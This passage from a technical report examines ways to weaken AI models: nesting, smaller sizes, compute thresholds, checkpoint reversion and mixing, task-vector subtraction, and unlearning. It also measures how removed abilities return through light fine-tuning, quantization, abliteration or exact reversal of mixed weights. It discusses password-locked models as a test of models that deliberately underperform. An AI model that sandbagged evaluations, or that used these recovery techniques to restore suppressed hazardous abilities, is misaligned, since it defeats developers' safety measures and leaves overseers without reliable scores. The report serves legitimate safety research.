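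The three sizes share the long training texts, so giving more to one leaves less for the others. When each size got an equal share, the full model scored 72.3% on the AIME 2025 competition. When the full model got half of the texts, it scored 75.8%, slightly better than before the conversion. Averaged over six tests, the full model scored 77.4%, the same as the original model, and the smallest scored 70.6%.

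The next version extended the method to a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, using 160 billion tokens. *Star Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports these scores, with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B for comparison.

| Test | 12B, nested | 23B, nested | 30B, full | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 78.5% | 85.6% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 57.4% | 69.8% | 72.1% | 70.8% |
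| LiveCodeBench, programming | 55.2% | 67.3% | 72.7% | 68.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, harder exam questions | 68.3% | 76.1% | 78.6% | 81.1% |
| Tau-Bench, airline customer service | 24.7% | 38.7% | 43.3% | 52.7% |

The 23-billion-weight version scores a few points lower than the 30-billion-weight version on most tests. The 12-billion-weight version is clearly weaker, particularly at programming and airline bookings. Competition mathematics scores fall less than science scores in these smaller models, although they dropped early in models damaged by pruning or rounding.

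Nesting could also give a developer something like CoreLocker's key for a language model. Software can extract a smaller model from the full file without further training. The full file takes up 58.9 gigabytes and the smallest model 23.2, so a developer could distribute the smallest model and keep the remaining 35.7 gigabytes private. Users would have a model that works properly, and adding the private part back would restore the full model exactly. However, Nvidia's researchers designed nesting to save memory and training costs, and they did not measure how much ability a thief could restore by retraining the smallest model.

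The smallest version is also only about 2.5 times smaller than the original, and Taghibakhshi and colleagues describe a tenfold reduction as an open challenge. An operator who keeps the full file on a server can switch sizes for each request, but anyone who steals that file gets the largest model.

### Do fewer weights mean a safely limited model?

Making a model smaller is a weak way to limit its capability, even if nothing else changes. In Kaplan and colleagues' fits, halving the number of weights raises a model's loss by only about 5%, and dividing the number by ten raises the loss by about 19%, provided there is plenty of data. Developers also keep finding better data and training methods, which make models of the same size more capable.

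The smallest model in *Nemotron Elastic* has 6 billion weights and scored 77.6% on AIME 2024. Earlier in 2025, s1, with 32 billion weights, scored 57% even with lengthened reasoning. The newer model did much better with less than a fifth of the weights, though this compares them on only one competition, and s1 was an inexpensive fine-tuning experiment.

The 2026 results are more mixed. The nested 12-billion-weight model comes within two points of Qwen3-30B, which is two and a half times larger and about a year older, on AIME 2025. It is still 13 points behind on science, programming and exam questions. A limit of 20 billion weights, set in 2025 to rule out mathematical ability like Qwen3-30B's, would have failed within about a year. It would have worked against this particular model if the aim had been to rule out Qwen3-30B's knowledge of science.

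Over longer periods, smaller models have closed larger gaps on general knowledge too. In 2022 Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, scored 67.6% on MMLU, while Gopher, with 280 billion weights and the same amount of training computation, scored 60.0%. Two years later the Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights scored 65.3%, nearly matching Chinchilla and far above the 43.9% of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Newer models may score higher partly because some of the test's questions leaked into their training data.

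A cap on parameter count would therefore have to fall every year or so to keep excluding the same abilities. It would also need a rule for mixture-of-experts models, since the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron uses only 3.6 billion parameters for each token. A draft AI law that Chinese scholars published in 2024 listed parameter count, computation and scale of use among the possible criteria for stricter regulation.

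Thresholds based on training computation work better for models like Llama 3, because they count the long training of a small model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above $10^{25}$ FLOPs, and a US executive order, since revoked, required reports above $10^{26}$. But developers can use distillation to get around these thresholds as well, if a regulator counts only the student's own training. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommend that regulators assume reusing another model reduces the training computation needed by a factor of up to about ten.

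A user can also make up for some of a small model's weakness by running it for longer, which is more practical because small models take little computation to run. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of computation at runtime can replace about 99% of the training computation, within certain limits. A thief who steals the smaller replacement model could also expand it into a larger one, which takes 20% to 76% less computation than training the larger model from scratch.

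### The weaker model may already exist

Developers often train several sizes anyway, because customers have different budgets and hardware. Meta released Llama 3.1 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion weights. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion weights. The seven smaller ones together took about $4.4 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs, 14% of what the largest took, according to the figures in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). Pruning and distillation further reduce the compute needed for the additional sizes.

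A company that already has a family like this can replace its largest model without any new training. It can use an older model too, as when Claude Opus 4.8 handled some of Fable 5's requests. The developer may also have saved copies of the strong model from earlier in its training. These copies are weaker than their number of training tokens would suggest, because developers make progressively smaller changes to the weights towards the end of a run. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* found that a model stopped before then has a higher loss than one whose schedule was planned for that amount of data.

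## What do the fine-tuning stages add, and can they be undone or used to weaken a model?

Developers usually save a copy of a model, called a checkpoint, at the end of each training stage, so going back a stage takes almost no work. How much this weakens the model depends on what the later stages added.

### One model, stage by stage

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, publishes scores for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, along with the checkpoints and training data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they built Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights. Ai2's newer suite, described in *Introducing Olmicro*, contains only pretrained models with at most 2.7 billion weights, so it can't show what the later stages do. The computation figures below come from *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026).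 A GPU-hour is one hour on one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Stage | What the model learns from | GPU-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, papers and code | 1,050,000 | 86% |
| Midtraining | Two runs on 100 billion tokens of selected text, much of it mathematics, code and questions with answers | 29,000 | 2.4% |
| Long-context training | 100 billion tokens, a third of them from long documents | 23,500 | 1.9% |
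| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.25 million worked answers | 18,100 | 1.5% |
| Preference training | Pairs of answers, one clearly better than the other | 700 | 0.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | Its own attempts, with rewards for good ones | 95,900 | 7.9% |

The first three stages produce what developers call the base model. Midtraining used less than 3% as much computation as pretraining, but it raised the average mathematics score from 48.4 to 69.7 and the average programming score from 29.8 to 39.7. The score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, rose only from 71.7 to 76.9. The model therefore gained a good deal of its mathematical ability during midtraining, when it already had most of its general knowledge.

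Supervised fine-tuning then taught the model to reason at length. The base model scored 43.8% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the fine-tuned model scored 95.6%. Not all of the gain can be new skill, because Ettinger and colleagues tested the two models differently and the fine-tuned model writes out long reasoning before it answers. The worked answers used for training came largely from two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, so this stage was a form of distillation.

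The remaining stages had much more uneven effects. Ettinger and colleagues first released the model after about five days of reinforcement learning, then continued the same run for another 21 days.

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2025, harder mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
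| LiveCodeBench, programming | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench, following precise instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| PopQA, factual recall | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval, general chat | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety tests | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

Preference training, the cheapest stage by far, produced most of the later gain in programming. Reinforcement learning affected instruction following and safety the most. It also made the model worse at recalling facts and at ordinary conversation.

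### Does reinforcement learning create ability?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Going back to a checkpoint from before that stage would remove any new abilities, but abilities the model already had would still be there, and someone could elicit them with enough effort.

In the usual version, the model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each one a reward $r$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to increase the average reward,

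$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right],$$

where $x$ is a problem, $y$ is an attempt and $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model's probabilities.

To separate ability from reliability, researchers use pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If $c$ out of $n$ attempts at a problem were correct, the estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

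With one success in 64 attempts, for example, pass@1 is 1.6%, pass@8 is 12.5% and pass@64 is 100%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

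A model given that many attempts might reach a correct answer by guessing. To check this, the researchers took problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics test, that the model solved less than 5% of the time, and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. The original model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a smaller model. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 GSM8K problems that it had previously got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. The original model solved each of them within 64 randomly sampled attempts.

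Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, got much of the improvement without training. A model normally produces each possible answer with some probability $p$, but they sampled answers in proportion to $p^4$. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes sixteen times as likely. There are too many possible answers to list, so their software approximated this by repeatedly rewriting an answer from random points and keeping or rejecting each new version according to the probability the model gave it. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

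| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval, programming |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Sampling that favours likely tokens | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% |

Changing one standard setting (second row) improved the MATH-500 score two thirds as much as reinforcement learning did. Karan and Du's method improved it almost nine tenths as much, but the model had to generate about nine times as many tokens.

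Other researchers have found cases where reinforcement learning does add ability. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved the success rate on the first attempt but not within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could occasionally solve, raised the success rate within 128 attempts on harder problems. Training on problems that were far too hard for the models was much less effective.

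Standard reinforcement learning tends to stay within the original model's limits because it rarely finds correct answers to problems the model almost never solves. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has less than a 1% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so there is usually nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives the same explanation and proposes a curriculum as a way past those limits.

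Zhai, Shao and colleagues argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) that tasks with tools are different. They tested a model with a search tool on 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first. With up to 64 attempts at each question, the original model solved 77 and the trained one solved 81, gaining five that the original had failed and losing one that it had solved. This is rather thin evidence. On mathematics problems, which the training didn't include, the trained model gained three and lost three, so a few results seem to differ by chance.

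Reinforcement learning seems mostly to make a model's existing abilities more reliable and to add some new ability just beyond what it could already do. But most of these experiments used small models and fairly short training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found a modest but real gain in reasoning after sustained training, and Olmo 3 was still improving when Ai2 stopped training it for lack of computing power. The longer runs at leading companies may add more.

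Reliability also matters a lot in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes a 20-step task without a mistake 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it does so 82% of the time. Returning a model to its state before reinforcement learning could therefore make it much worse at working alone, even if it can still do each step.

### Releasing an earlier checkpoint

If Ai2 had decided that the final Olmo 3 Think was too capable, releasing the checkpoint from after supervised fine-tuning instead would have been a bad trade. That checkpoint is only somewhat weaker at mathematics, scoring 66.2 on AIME 2025 compared with the final model's 78.1, and its MATH and MMLU scores are almost the same. But it does much worse on safety tests, scoring 64.8 compared with 83.6.

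Going back to the base model would undo the training on worked examples of long reasoning, but also the training on about 86,000 examples that taught the model to handle unsafe requests. These safety examples made up roughly 4% of the supervised training data, so a developer could train the base model again on the safety and conversation examples alone. When Ettinger and colleagues added safety examples to a small training mix, the model's MATH score stayed at about 74%, so safety training apparently doesn't have to improve a model's mathematics much.

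Anyone with the weights could also restore the reasoning. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 15.7% on the AIME 2024 competition in Ai2's tests. The s1 model, made by training Qwen on 1,000 worked problems, scored 50% before its makers lengthened its reasoning. The two groups tested their models differently, but this is a large gain from very little training.

An earlier checkpoint may even be stronger for some purposes. Yue and colleagues found that the share of problems a model could solve within 256 attempts fell as reinforcement learning went on. Someone who can check answers automatically can run the earlier model many times and keep the answers that work. An attacker can easily check code that breaks into a computer by running it on a test machine, but a recipe for a dangerous pathogen is much harder to check. Going back to an earlier checkpoint therefore probably protects less against hacking than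 against biological weapons.

### Mixing two checkpoints

A developer who finds the earlier checkpoint too weak and the later one too strong can average their weights. If $\theta_0$ is the earlier set of weights and $\theta_1$ the later one, the mixture is

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0).$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the earlier model and setting it to 1 gives the later one. If fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.020 to 0.028, $\alpha = 0.5$ makes it 0.024.

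Averaging two models' weights works only if the weights correspond, as they usually do for two checkpoints from the same training run but not for networks trained separately. For example, if a network multiplies its input by 4 and then by 0.5, and fine-tuning changes the 4 to 4.2, the averaged network multiplies the input by 2.05, halfway between the original's 2 and the fine-tuned model's 2.1.

However, ability doesn't have to change evenly with $\alpha$. In 2021 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues mixed an image-recognition model with its fine-tuned version. On ImageNet, a standard test, the original scored about 77%, the fine-tuned model about 86% and the even mixture about 87%, so going halfway back to the original removed none of the ability. Ai2 averages models to improve them. Its two midtraining runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on mathematics, and the model made by averaging them scored 69.7.

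A developer would therefore have to measure the whole curve separately for each ability. Between preference training and the end of reinforcement learning, Olmo 3's safety score rose by 18 points and its AIME 2025 score by 7, while its factual recall fell by 6. No single value of $\alpha$ is likely to make that model weaker at everything.

Mixing has another weakness if the earlier checkpoint is public, as it is for many open-weight models. Anyone who knows or can guess $\alpha$ can then recover the stronger model with

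$$\theta_1 = \theta_0 + \frac{\theta(\alpha) - \theta_0}{\alpha}.$$

In the example, the mixed weight of 0.024 is 0.004 above the original. Adding double that difference to the original gives 0.028 again. The result is exact apart from rounding and requires no training.

### Subtracting a skill

The same arithmetic can go below the starting point. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues called the change from fine-tuning a task vector, $\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{original}}$, and subtracted it from the original model:

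$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{original}} - \lambda\tau.$$

A weight that fine-tuning raised from 0.020 to 0.028 becomes 0.012 if $\lambda = 1$. A developer chooses $\lambda$ by testing how much of the skill is gone and how much the subtraction has damaged the model's other skills.

Ilharco and colleagues did this for eight image-recognition tasks. Their largest model's accuracy on the subtracted task fell by about 46 percentage points on average, while its accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on toxic text and subtracted the resulting change in its weights. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as before.

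This form of selective throttling takes little compute. To subtract an ability, though, the developer first has to train a copy of the model that is better at it. For a skill such as writing exploits, this means briefly creating a more dangerous model. Classifying images and avoiding toxic language are also very different from the planning and programming skills that worry developers most. Other unlearning methods act on the model more directly.

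### Training a model to perform worse

A developer could also fine-tune a model to give worse answers. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) shows that this may achieve little. The researchers tested whether developers could uncover an ability that a model has but doesn't show, as might happen if it deliberately underperformed on a test. They made such models themselves so that they would know which abilities were hidden.

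Researchers fine-tuned a capable model to give its own good answers if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate answers collected from a much weaker model. Without the password, the model looks weak to a user. All the ability is still in the weights, since the password brings it back.

The researchers then tried to restore the ability without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good worked answers was often enough, and the answers could even come from a narrower subject than the one the researchers wanted to unlock. Unlocking one skill could unlock others, including some with a different password. When the researchers had no good answers but could judge the model's attempts, reinforcement learning also often worked, though less reliably.

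A developer who trains a model to perform worse would leave out the password and might train it for longer, which could make the ability harder to recover. But the experiment shows that a model can convincingly imitate a weaker one without losing much of its ability, so its low scores are a poor guide to how well it would perform after a few hours of retraining.

### Why hidden abilities come back

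In 2023 Samyak Jain and colleagues studied how fine-tuning changes small networks whose abilities they knew in advance, such as counting how often a symbol occurs. After fine-tuning on a different task, the networks usually still contained the computation behind the old ability, even though the new ability seemed to have replaced it. Fine-tuning had added a small change on top of the old computation, which the researchers called a wrapper. A little more training on a related task quickly revived the old ability.

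Jiaming Ji and colleagues found something similar in language models in 2024. When they fine-tuned a model and then trained it in the opposite direction, the fine-tuned behaviour disappeared quickly at first, then more slowly once the model was close to its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining. They attributed the effect to the different amounts of data used in each stage. Olmo 3's pretraining, for example, used about 250 times as many tokens as its supervised fine-tuning.

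This makes fine-tuning a less promising way to weaken a model, because the abilities a developer wants to suppress often come from pretraining. It also means brief retraining can remove a model's safety training, which is a late and fairly small change.

Yet fine-tuning sometimes damages abilities it wasn't meant to change. Olmo 3's average mathematics score fell from 69.7 to 61.4 during long-context training, although two thirds of the text in that stage came from the midtraining mix. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 200 expert examples of using a search tool. On the questions that needed two linked searches, the fine-tuned model failed seven that the original could solve and solved three that the original couldn't. The losses remained when the model had 64 attempts, so lower reliability alone doesn't explain them, though chance may explain some.

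In another case, the ability was hard to measure even before training. Karan and Du report that reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered Phi-3.5-mini's programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%. For example, when asked to find strings that start with a given prefix, the trained model wrote a program that looked for the prefix twice in a row. But 21.3% was far below the original model's real ability, since it scored 58.5% when the software favoured likely tokens and 73.2% with Karan and Du's sampling method.

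Accidental damage of this kind is hard to use as a safeguard because the developer doesn't choose which abilities get worse. It is a good reason to repeat the safety tests after any fine-tuning, even for a harmless purpose.

### What it costs to repeat the later stages

If a developer shrinks a base model or changes its pretraining, the new model needs the fine-tuning stages too. For Olmo 3 Think, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning together took about 115,000 GPU-hours, or 10% of the base model's total. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues assume, this costs about $230,000. The same stages took about 12,500 GPU-hours, or $25,000, for the version with 7 billion weights.

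These figures cover only the final runs. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments and failed runs in each of the three stages used at least ten times as much computation as the final runs. A developer who already has a working recipe can skip most but not all of this experimentation. Ai2 worked out its recipe on models with 7 billion weights or fewer, and still tried four learning rates for supervised fine-tuning on the larger model. The later stages took nine of the 56 days Ai2 needed to train and test the first version.

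Reinforcement learning accounts for more than four fifths of the cost of these stages. Most of that goes into generating the model's attempts at tasks, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens each. Reinforcement learning, including experiments, used 17% of the computation in the Olmo 3 project, not counting the generation of training data. Morrison and colleagues expect this share to grow as developers train models on longer tasks with tools. If a company spends as much on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, replacing the base model and repeating reinforcement learning would cost twice as much as pretraining alone.

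The later stages take much less compute without the long reasoning. Ai2 also made an ordinary chat version of the larger model, and the stages specific to it took only 7,100 GPU-hours. A developer who wants a weaker model may prefer to leave the long reasoning out.

Fine-tuning can be transferred to a new base model, rather than repeated, when the new model is a lightly retrained version of the old one. In 2023 Shih-Cheng Huang and colleagues subtracted the weights of Llama 2's base version from those of its chat version and added the difference to a base model that had been further pretrained in another language. The resulting model could follow instructions and converse in that language. The two base models must have matrices of the same size and weights that still correspond, so the method doesn't work for a smaller model or one pretrained from scratch.

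For those, the developer can fine-tune the new model on answers written by the finished one. At Olmo 3's size, supervised fine-tuning took about a fifth as much computation as reinforcement learning, although generating the answers with the finished model takes computation too. Yue and colleagues found that this distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, can give a model new ways of reasoning. Distillation could therefore bring back the abilities that the developer shrank the model to remove, unless the developer leaves out answers that use them.

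## Can one ability be removed after training while the rest is kept?

Unlearning is the attempt to train or edit one ability out of a finished model. It might suit a model that is useful in general but contains too much information about, say, pathogens. Current methods can make a model fail tests of the unwanted ability while barely changing its other scores. In most experiments, though, the ability came back after a little retraining, and sometimes without any.

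The AI safety researcher Stephen Casper made the case for unlearning in a 2023 post, *Deep Forgetting and Unlearning for Safely Scoped LLMs*. Developers had trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but the harmful knowledge was still in the weights. Users kept finding prompts that got around the refusals, and light fine-tuning removed the refusals altogether. Casper wanted models in high-stakes settings to know only what their work requires, because a model can't cause harm with an ability it lacks, even in a situation nobody foresaw.

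By his standard, a model whose bioterrorism knowledge has been successfully removed should fail questions about making pathogens, even if the questions are in a rare language, the prompts are manipulative, the model has been lightly fine-tuned, or it is given the relevant papers. It should still pass a school biology exam.

### Stating the problem

The developer starts with the trained weights $\theta_0$ and two collections of text. The forget set shows the ability to remove, and the retain set stands for everything the model should keep. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, write the goal as

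$$\max_{\theta}\; L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_0) \leq \epsilon.$$

The new weights $\theta$ should predict the forget set as badly as possible while raising the loss on the retain set by at most a small amount $\epsilon$.

This leaves out the opponent. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, therefore also require

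$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}(B),\; f \in \mathcal{F}} M_f\big(a(\theta)\big) \leq \tau,$$

where $a$ is any attack that fits within a budget $B$, such as a short retraining run, $f$ is any way of putting the question, and $M_f$ is the resulting score on the unwanted ability. The score has to stay below the threshold $\tau$ for every combination, so a single attack or format that works is enough for the removal to fail. They measure the score at the precision in which people will actually run the model.

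Their programming tests allowed the model's score on each of two neighbouring languages to fall by less than 10 percentage points, and its loss on general text to rise by less than 0.05. A 0.05 rise in loss raises perplexity by about 5%.

### How the main methods work

The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by changing the weights to make the forget set less likely. Developers usually combine it with normal training on the retain set, which gives the loss $-L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$. The first term has no lower limit, so training can keep lowering the total by making the model worse at the forget set, and the damage spreads to its other abilities.

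Preference-style methods reduce this problem. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forget set as answers that people disliked and lowers their probability relative to the original model's. In a simpler version that Proud and Fram also tried, each unwanted example adds

$$-\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma(\beta\,\bar{\ell}),$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the model's average loss per token on the example, $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Once $\bar{\ell}$ is large, this expression is close to zero and hardly changes, so training stops pushing.

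Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the vectors inside the network instead of on its outputs. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced it together with a large set of multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because the questions cover knowledge that lies close to the dangerous details without giving those details away. RMU takes these steps:

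1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, chooses one layer, and picks a random direction $u$ that stays the same throughout.
2. The software runs hazardous text through the model and measures how far the vectors at that layer are from $c\,u$, a point some distance along the random direction.
3. It runs ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles, through both copies and measures how far apart their vectors are.
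4. It adjusts the weights in the chosen layer and the two layers before it to reduce both distances, then repeats the process with new text.

If $h_\theta(x)$ is the vector at the chosen layer for text $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\lVert h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\lVert h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\theta_0}(x_r)\rVert^2,$$

where $x_f$ comes from the forget set and $x_r$ from the retain set. Suppose the vectors had only two numbers and $c\,u$ was $(4, 3)$. A virology passage that produces $(3, -1)$ contributes $1 + 16 = 17$. If an ordinary passage used to produce $(2, 2)$ and now produces $(2, 1.5)$, the squared distance is 0.25, and with $\alpha = 100$ it contributes 25. The software would therefore correct the small drift on ordinary text before pushing the virology passage much further. After training, hazardous text produces a vector that the later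 layers can't make much use of.

RMU did well on the tests of its time. Guessing gives 25% on all three.

| Model | Biology questions, before and after | Cybersecurity questions, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7%, 31.2% | 44.0%, 28.2% | 58.1%, 57.1% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3%, 30.7% | 49.7%, 29.0% | 72.6%, 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8%, 34.0% | 52.0%, 30.8% | 68.2%, 67.1% |

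Simple detectors trained on the edited models' internal vectors also did only slightly better than guessing, which suggested that the knowledge was gone, but later tests showed otherwise. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers have broken state-of-the-art unlearning by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. A model can't learn virology from unrelated text, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

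### Rounding can bring knowledge back

Some unlearned models recover the removed knowledge without further training. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to forget news articles or the Harry Potter novels, using gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO). With methods that also protected the knowledge meant to be kept, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised this to 83%.

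Rounding can undo unlearning because these methods change each weight very little. If 4-bit rounding turns a weight of 0.55 into 0.6, and unlearning has only moved that weight to 0.54, it still becomes 0.6, so the rounded model is the same as it would have been without unlearning. Larger changes would survive the rounding but do more damage to the abilities meant to be kept. In earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite, gradient ascent lowered performance on the retain set by 18% with protection and by nearly 100% without it.

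People routinely round open-weight models, so a user could restore the removed knowledge without meaning to.

### Facts that a model recognises but won't state

Proud and Fram, who work at the AI company Reflection, ran the broadest recent test of whether unlearning is good enough for open-weight models. They wanted a method that a developer could apply after a safety test had flagged a dangerous ability, and that would preserve related skills and withstand fine-tuning and abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the internal direction behind a model's refusals. None of the methods they tested met all these requirements. They used public models with between 67 million and 8 billion weights, mostly Qwen3-8B, and tried to remove harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge: geography facts, invented facts about film directors, and Perl programming.

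Their geography experiment used two copies of Qwen3-8B trained to refuse certain questions, and to name a plausible wrong place if someone removed the refusals. Both copies refused all 159 test questions, such as what the capital of Canada is. The researchers then had a much smaller model suggest answers, such as Toronto, Vancouver and Ottawa, and asked both copies a yes-or-no question about each one. When the suggestions included the right answer, the copies favoured it 90.8% of the time, compared with 96.2% for the intact model.

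This wouldn't have helped an attacker much. Over all 159 facts, including those where nobody suggested the right answer, the defended models were right 83.7% of the time, slightly less often than the small model's own majority answer, which was right 85.2% of the time. It also isn't surprising that a model trained to refuse still knows the answer.

The results for RMU are more worrying, because RMU is meant to remove the knowledge. In eight runs that edited a deep layer, the models ranked the right completion first for only 47% to 60% of the facts. But when the researchers compared how likely the models were to answer yes to each candidate, the right answer came first every time, so the models still had the facts. All 24 RMU settings they tried on geography also damaged other abilities more than the limits allowed.

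A developer who tests in only one format, or with only one attack, can therefore mistake a blocked answer for missing knowledge. Proud and Fram trained some models to keep refusing after abliteration, and these models still refused at least 89% of the time when abliterated. Fine-tuning removed the refusals from all of them within eight steps, the fewest the researchers measured.

### Perl: a cliff or a quick recovery

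It is also hard to know when to stop removing a skill such as programming. Proud and Fram applied RMU to all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B and checked whether its Perl programs ran correctly. The share of correct programs started at 93.9% and declined slowly for hundreds of training steps, then fell from 45.5% to 11.4% between steps 367 and 373.

That figure comes from a single run, but other broad edits were also hard to stop at the right point. A method that replaces internal vectors with noise removed much of the model's Perl ability in one step every time, and later reduced its success in Bash, another programming language, by 20 to 25 points. The probability that the model gave to correct Perl text was a poor warning sign, since the same probability occurred with very different rates of working programs. When the researchers tried to stop the all-layer edit while it was running, three of five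 runs damaged Bash before reaching the target for Perl. After they added Bash examples to the retain set, all five new runs still damaged Bash first.

When the researchers edited only one layer, performance declined gradually, and they could choose a clean stopping point in all five runs. They aimed only to remove a little over half of the model's Perl ability. But all five models regained at least half of what they had lost after training on just 8 examples.

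The edits precise enough to control were shallow, and the broader ones damaged related skills. The number of layers may not be the cause, because the edits also varied in strength and position. But the experiment shows that a developer could easily stay within the limit on side effects and still fail the recovery test.

### Edits that disappear when a developer saves the model

Developers usually train a model with 32 bits per weight and release it with 16. In the common bf16 format, a weight of about 0.0123 can only change in steps of roughly 0.00006. If unlearning changes it by 0.00001, the released weight is the same as before. In general, a change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight can be lost in rounding.

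In Proud and Fram's early Perl runs, training made correct Perl text less probable, as intended, but the effect was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved copies than in the models during training. A larger follow-up on removal was inconclusive. Recovery tests gave clearer results. Rounding erased 82% of the recovered ability after the gentlest retraining, but almost none of it after retraining with larger updates.

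Rounding is no defence, since an attacker can use larger updates, but it can make tests on the training copy misleading. The developer may believe that an ability is gone when the released model still has it, or may record a successful recovery that would disappear in the released format.

### Can a developer find the right weights first?

If an ability had its own weights, a developer could delete them and leave the rest alone. Proud and Fram tested four methods that try to locate a fact or concept before removing it, and none clearly beat an untargeted edit. One method broke a 67-million-weight model into components, but couldn't remove the facts it had been fitted to without damaging neighbouring facts. Another lowered accuracy on the targeted film facts from 90% to between 66% and 70% before it harmed other film facts. Removal by a third method seemed to resist recovery, but so did several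 edits to randomly chosen features.

Das and Roy are more optimistic. Their method, LOCUS, starts with pairs of prompts that are alike except that one is hazardous and the other harmless. It swaps the two prompts' internal vectors in one part of the network at a time to find the parts where a swap changes the model's ability to answer. Within those parts, it finds the few directions in which hazardous and harmless prompts differ most. It then finds the directions that other abilities use, and removes only the part of the hazardous directions that is at right angles to them. Finally, it does some further unlearning, changing only the same small set of weights.

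These are the results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over the biology, cybersecurity and chemistry questions in WMDP.

| Method | Score on hazardous questions | Other abilities kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 100% |
| Gradient ascent on the whole model | 39.8% | 87.4% |
| Gradient ascent with a retain set | 41.3% | 91.2% |
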